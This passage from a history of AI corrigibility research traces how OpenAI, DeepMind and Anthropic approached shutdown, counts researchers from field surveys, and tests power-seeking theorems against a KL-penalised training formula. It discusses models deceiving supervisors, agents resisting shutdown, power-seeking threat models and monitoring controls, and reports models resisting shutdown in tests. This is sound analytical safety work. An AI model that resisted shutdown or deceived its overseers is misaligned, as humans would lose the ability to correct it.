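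In 2023 OpenAI turned the last part of this plan into a project called Superalignment. The 2023 review put the project's size at perhaps 30 people and its computing budget at about $100 million, a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured. It put the causal incentives group's resources at a small fraction of DeepMind's.

One could argue that OpenAI was working on shutdown indirectly. If people can supervise a model well enough to make it do what they want, it should also stop when they ask. The 2023 review makes this connection in passing, describing scalable oversight as arguably an approach to corrigibility that uses almost no theory. But the 2015 problem arises because an agent may behave well under supervision and still have a reason to protect its goal. Larsen similarly complained that OpenAI's plan focused on giving the model the right objective and did not explain how to deal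 with a model that had learned to deceive its supervisors.

DeepMind kept more of the older concerns. In 2023, its safety team's main threat model was that flawed objectives and goal misgeneralisation would together lead to "misaligned power-seeking". Krakovna and Kramar, who published their theorem on power-seeking that year, were both on the team. Of the three companies' plans, DeepMind's came closest to the subject of Turner's theorems, though a team could worry about power-seeking without having read the theorems.

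The company's current plan is *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). Its lead author, Rohin Shah, knew the theorems in Turner's 2021 paper because he co-authored it. The plan's abstract describes two lines of defence against misaligned AI. The first is to make the model aligned through robust training and "amplified oversight", in which AI helps people to supervise AI. The second is to limit the damage a misaligned model could do, through monitoring and access control. This second line is a practical substitute for part of what Soares and colleagues wanted in 2015. They tried to remove an agent's reason to interfere with its shutdown switch, while access control is meant to stop the agent from interfering even if it has a reason to.

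Anthropic has gone back to something closer to the original idea of corrigibility. In the constitution it uses to train Claude, published in January 2026 in *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic asks the model to generally put safety first when its aims conflict, where safety means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the present phase of AI development. Anthropic's reason is that current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values without knowing it, and people need to be able to correct them. Soares and colleagues looked for a utility function that would guarantee this kind of cooperation, while Anthropic gives the model reasons and trains it to act on them. There is no theorem showing that this training will work, and the constitution does not depend on having one.

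The third of the annual reviews, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), lists OpenAI's public alignment agenda as "None" and reports no named successor to Superalignment. Much of OpenAI's public safety work now appears in the long reports it releases with its models.

### Counting the people

Larsen and Lifland spent about 75 hours on their survey. Larsen, who wrote most of it, was then on a summer training programme for alignment researchers. They wanted to describe what everyone in the field was doing, and estimated how many people were doing it. The annual reviews included similar estimates in full-time equivalents, which count two half-time workers as one.

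| Line of work | August 2022 | November 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal incentives | about 3 | 4–8 | 1–10 | no separate entry |
| Formal theory of corrigibility | no separate entry | 3 | 1–10 | 1–10 |
| OpenAI, alignment | 30 | about 30 | 10–50 | no figure |
| DeepMind, alignment | 20–25 | about 40 | no figure | no figure |

Anthropic had about 35 technical staff in 2022, not all of whom worked on safety, and MIRI had 11 researchers. On these figures, OpenAI had ten alignment researchers for each person in the causal incentives group.

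The ratio is too high because the group was a joint project of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and DeepMind. The survey lists the three people under Oxford but puts *Discovering Agents*, one of the group's main papers, under DeepMind, so some members were probably counted in DeepMind's total of 20 to 25. The increase from 3 to between 4 and 8 a year later may also come from counting the DeepMind members, since the 2023 list of names includes Everitt and Farquhar. The later ranges are too wide to show whether the group grew or shrank.

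The survey's text may be better evidence than its numbers. The first version left the group out. David Krueger, who ran a laboratory at Cambridge, pointed out that academic groups were missing and recommended this group to anyone interested in technical work. Another commenter had gained "a lot of clarity" from the 2019 paper that redrew proposals for safe AGI as influence diagrams, and called it accessible even to people with little training in causality. Larsen and Lifland apologised and later added an entry, in which Larsen admitted that he had not read the research in depth and did not see why causality was necessarily the best focus for theoretical work on alignment.

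Larsen was candid, and he had dozens of other groups to cover. But many newcomers probably first learned about the field from his survey, where they read that the causal incentives group existed and that Larsen, though well informed, had not found time to read its papers. LessWrong's editors featured the survey, one reader promised to send it to people who were new to alignment, and another had often seen it linked for newcomers.

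The discussion under the survey suggests one reason for this. A participant who had spent about two hours on academic papers could summarise each one quickly but struggled to see how it related to the risks of advanced AI. Others replied that academics had just as much trouble with forum posts, and that each side expected the other to adopt its format. The causal incentives group's introductory forum posts only partly solved this problem, since most of its results were in conference papers.

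By November 2023 the reviewers had added an entry on the formal theory of corrigibility. They listed Marcus Hutter, Michael Cohen and Michael Osborne, but put a question mark for the year's results. A reader then supplied some, including a submission to the AI Alignment Awards. The reviewers also praised a forum thread about corrigibility, but complained that none of its contributors were working on the subject. Gavin, who wrote the review's introduction, recalled entering the field about five years earlier and thought its active lines of research had changed completely since then.

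These numbers look less dismal next to those for other theoretical work. In the same review, two people were working on infra-Bayesianism, about two on natural abstractions (the hypothesis that very different minds will form similar concepts), and four on shard theory. With four to eight people, causal incentives was one of the larger theoretical projects. All of these projects were far smaller than the efforts at companies. The reviewers guessed that about 1,000 people were improving models through human feedback and similar methods, though much of that work is ordinary product development.

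*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) noted that the causal incentives group took its name from its original goal of designing environments in which agents had no incentive to misbehave, and that it now used causal models to understand agents more generally. In 2025 the reviewers dropped the group's separate entry and listed it among DeepMind's safety teams. The group seems to have become less visible more than less active, since the listing places it closer to a laboratory's agenda than most theoretical work has come.

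The later reviews included more work on corrigibility. The 2024 edition lists three new proposals, including Harms's CAST and a paper by Thornley on agents with incomplete preferences. For 2025, Arb Research found ten pieces of formal work on corrigibility, including a version of the off-switch game in which the human and the robot each see only part of the situation. It found 44 on sparse coding, a technique for breaking a network's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. These counts are rough, since the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, and a reader of the original post found invented titles in another section of the list.

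The review's companion website also sorts research agendas by the problems they might help with. It lists six agendas for the problem that an agent pursuing a goal has reason to resist shutdown or modification, and 24 for the difficulty of specifying human values. Some of the six focus mainly on other questions, such as how an agent can change itself without losing its goals.

### The order of events

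Language models are the most popular explanation for changes in AI safety research after 2020. OpenAI published GPT-3, the first model to write fluent text on almost any subject, in mid-2020. It released versions trained to follow instructions in January 2022 and ChatGPT that November. Within a few years, researchers who had been reasoning about hypothetical agents could experiment on real ones.

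But several signs of neglect are older than GPT-3. MIRI left Carey's paper out of its examples of recent work in March 2018, Hubinger raised his objection to Holtman's design in 2019, and Holtman was rewriting his paper to attract more readers in April 2020, a month before GPT-3 appeared.

The fall in technical safety papers in 2020 doesn't fit the explanation well either, because most of that year's papers must have been under way before anyone outside OpenAI had used GPT-3.

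Interest in shutdown research continued after language models arrived. Turner's theorems had their greatest success at the end of 2021. The AI Alignment Awards opened in the same month that ChatGPT was released, and most of their prize money for corrigibility went to work that proved theorems. The three proposals in the 2024 review appeared when almost everyone else in the field was studying language models. Language models may have drawn attention away from shutdown research, but they also gave some people a new reason to do it.

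Other theoretical work attracted researchers in the same years. The Alignment Research Center, Paul Christiano's group of three, was working on "eliciting latent knowledge". Suppose one network predicts what will happen and a second must report the information behind those predictions. If people train the second on their own answers, it may learn to report what a person would think is true, because that is simpler to learn than how to extract the information from the first network. Christiano's group wanted a training method that would rule this out, in theory, for any network. Larsen considered this work one of the most promising approaches to alignment, though he wasn't sure a solution existed.

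Singular learning theory uses harder mathematics than anything in Holtman's papers. It applies ideas from statistics and geometry to the sudden changes that networks undergo in training, and by late 2023 about ten people were using it to study how networks develop. That is more people than the review found working on causal incentives, and several times as many as it found working on corrigibility. Researchers were evidently still willing to learn hard mathematics after 2020, at least when it described how networks train.

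"Guaranteed safe AI" attracted even more money. Its supporters want an AI system to supply a mathematical proof that each action it recommends will meet a safety specification, and a separate program to check the proof before anyone takes the action. The 2023 review estimated the resources behind one version at very roughly £50 million, with support from the British government. Like the 2015 paper, this approach calls for proofs about safety, but it doesn't need a theory of the network's goals, because the checker can reject a bad plan whatever goal produced it.

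### Did researchers change subject?

Language models could have reduced interest in the formal papers in two ways. They may have drawn researchers to a new subject, which would have reduced attention to all older theory about equally, including good theory. Or they may have made the theorems seem not to apply to the systems people were now building, which would mainly have reduced attention to results that depend on how an agent gets its goals.

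The companies had reasons to change subject. They needed their products to follow instructions, and according to *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a 2023 forum post, every laboratory was using human feedback and its variants to align its current models. Their researchers could also test ideas about human feedback on real models, while experiments of that kind could not have shown whether Holtman's proofs were right.

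The researchers' careers are mixed evidence. Leike moved from interruptibility to the oversight of language models, first at OpenAI and later at Anthropic. Turner took up shard theory in 2022, then methods for steering a model by changing its internal activity, and by 2025 was applying such methods to Gemini at DeepMind. Armstrong left to start a company, Aligned AI, but not to work on language models. One of its first problems concerned a classifier trained on photographs of lions in deserts and huskies in snow. Those photographs don't determine whether the classifier should recognise the animal or the background. Everitt and Carey continued to work on causal incentives, and the reviews of 2023 and 2024 still list both.

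Turner's case also shows that the two mechanisms can be hard to separate. He turned to language models because he had concluded that reward functions do not describe the goals of trained agents, but an observer who looked only at his list of publications would think he was following the fashion.

Language models may also have made people more impatient. Larsen expected AGI in about ten years. He gave infra-Bayesianism less than a 10 per cent chance of connecting with deep learning in that time, though he was much more optimistic if the field had longer. He called MIRI's work on the foundations of agency "wonderful", but doubted that it would be ready in time. Someone with this view could admire a theorem about shutdown and still advise a student to work on something else.

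### Did the theorems stop fitting?

Larsen's opinions are the clearest evidence for the second mechanism, because he made the same objection to several proposals. He thought assistance games might make sense in a world without deep learning, but was about 95 per cent confident that deep learning would lead to AGI. He thought the hard part was getting a deep-learning system to try to maximise the human's reward at all, which assistance games take for granted. Lifland also expected deep learning to reach AGI, with more than 80 per cent confidence.

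Larsen asked the same question about the other work of Dylan Hadfield-Menell, lead author on the off-switch game paper: how would anyone get this solution into a deep-learning system? He added that he would completely change his mind if there were a way to do it. He thought Armstrong's approach might work for an agent that explicitly plans with a utility function, but he could not see how to use it on a network trained end to end. One commenter replied that he expected AGI to be the explicit kind of agent, so he was happy to make that assumption. For both readers, the theory's value depended on how they expected people to build AI.

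Hubinger had raised much the same objection in 2019, but language models made it more persuasive. A developer first trains such a model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, and nothing in this stage corresponds to a task that shutdown would interrupt. Later training on human feedback does provide a reward function, but in its simplest form that function scores one answer at a time, so a model earns no extra reward in training by staying on after it has answered.

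Human feedback also works differently from the optimisation in the power-seeking theorems. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. In the ideal case, the trained model produces outcome y with a probability proportional to

p₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

where p₀(y) is the starting model's probability of that outcome, r(y) is its reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. When β is large the model stays close to where it started, and when β is small the reward takes over.

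We can apply this to the robot at the fork, where rewards of 1 to 4 can be assigned to shutdown and the three rooms in 24 ways. Suppose the starting model was trained on a lot of text about obedient machines and chooses shutdown 97 per cent of the time and each room 1 per cent of the time. If β is 1, then even when shutdown has the lowest reward, its weight is 0.97 × e¹ ≈ 2.64, against a total of 0.01 × (e² + e³ + e⁴) ≈ 0.82 for the rooms, so the trained model still shuts down about 76 per cent of the time. Shutdown is the most likely outcome for all 24 assignments, whereas the optimal policy would avoid it in 18.

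Turner's argument fails here because swapping two rewards no longer swaps the model's behaviour. The starting probabilities, which favour shutdown, stay the same. If β falls to 0.2, however, the reward matters much more, and the model prefers a room in 18 of the 24 assignments, as the theorem predicts. A starting model that gave shutdown a low probability would tilt the result towards the rooms.

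The mismatch is therefore large for a chatbot that developers have adjusted lightly, and it shrinks as they train harder on reward. This fits Turner and Tadepalli's prediction that better training methods would be more retargetable. A real network may not reach the formula's ideal result, so the calculation doesn't establish what any particular model will do.

The mismatch is a more serious problem for Holtman's design than for causal influence diagrams. Larsen objected that assistance games were unsuited to deep learning, but he didn't raise that objection to the diagrams, so neglect and disagreement are easier to tell apart for this group of papers.

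AI systems have since become somewhat more like the agents the theorems describe. By 2025 developers were training language models by reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps, where an action can lead to reward much later and an interruption can prevent the model from getting its reward. DeepMind's MONA paper used an influence diagram to study this kind of training. In the same year Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also at DeepMind, investigated whether models that had resisted shutdown in tests did so out of self-preservation or because an instruction was ambiguous.
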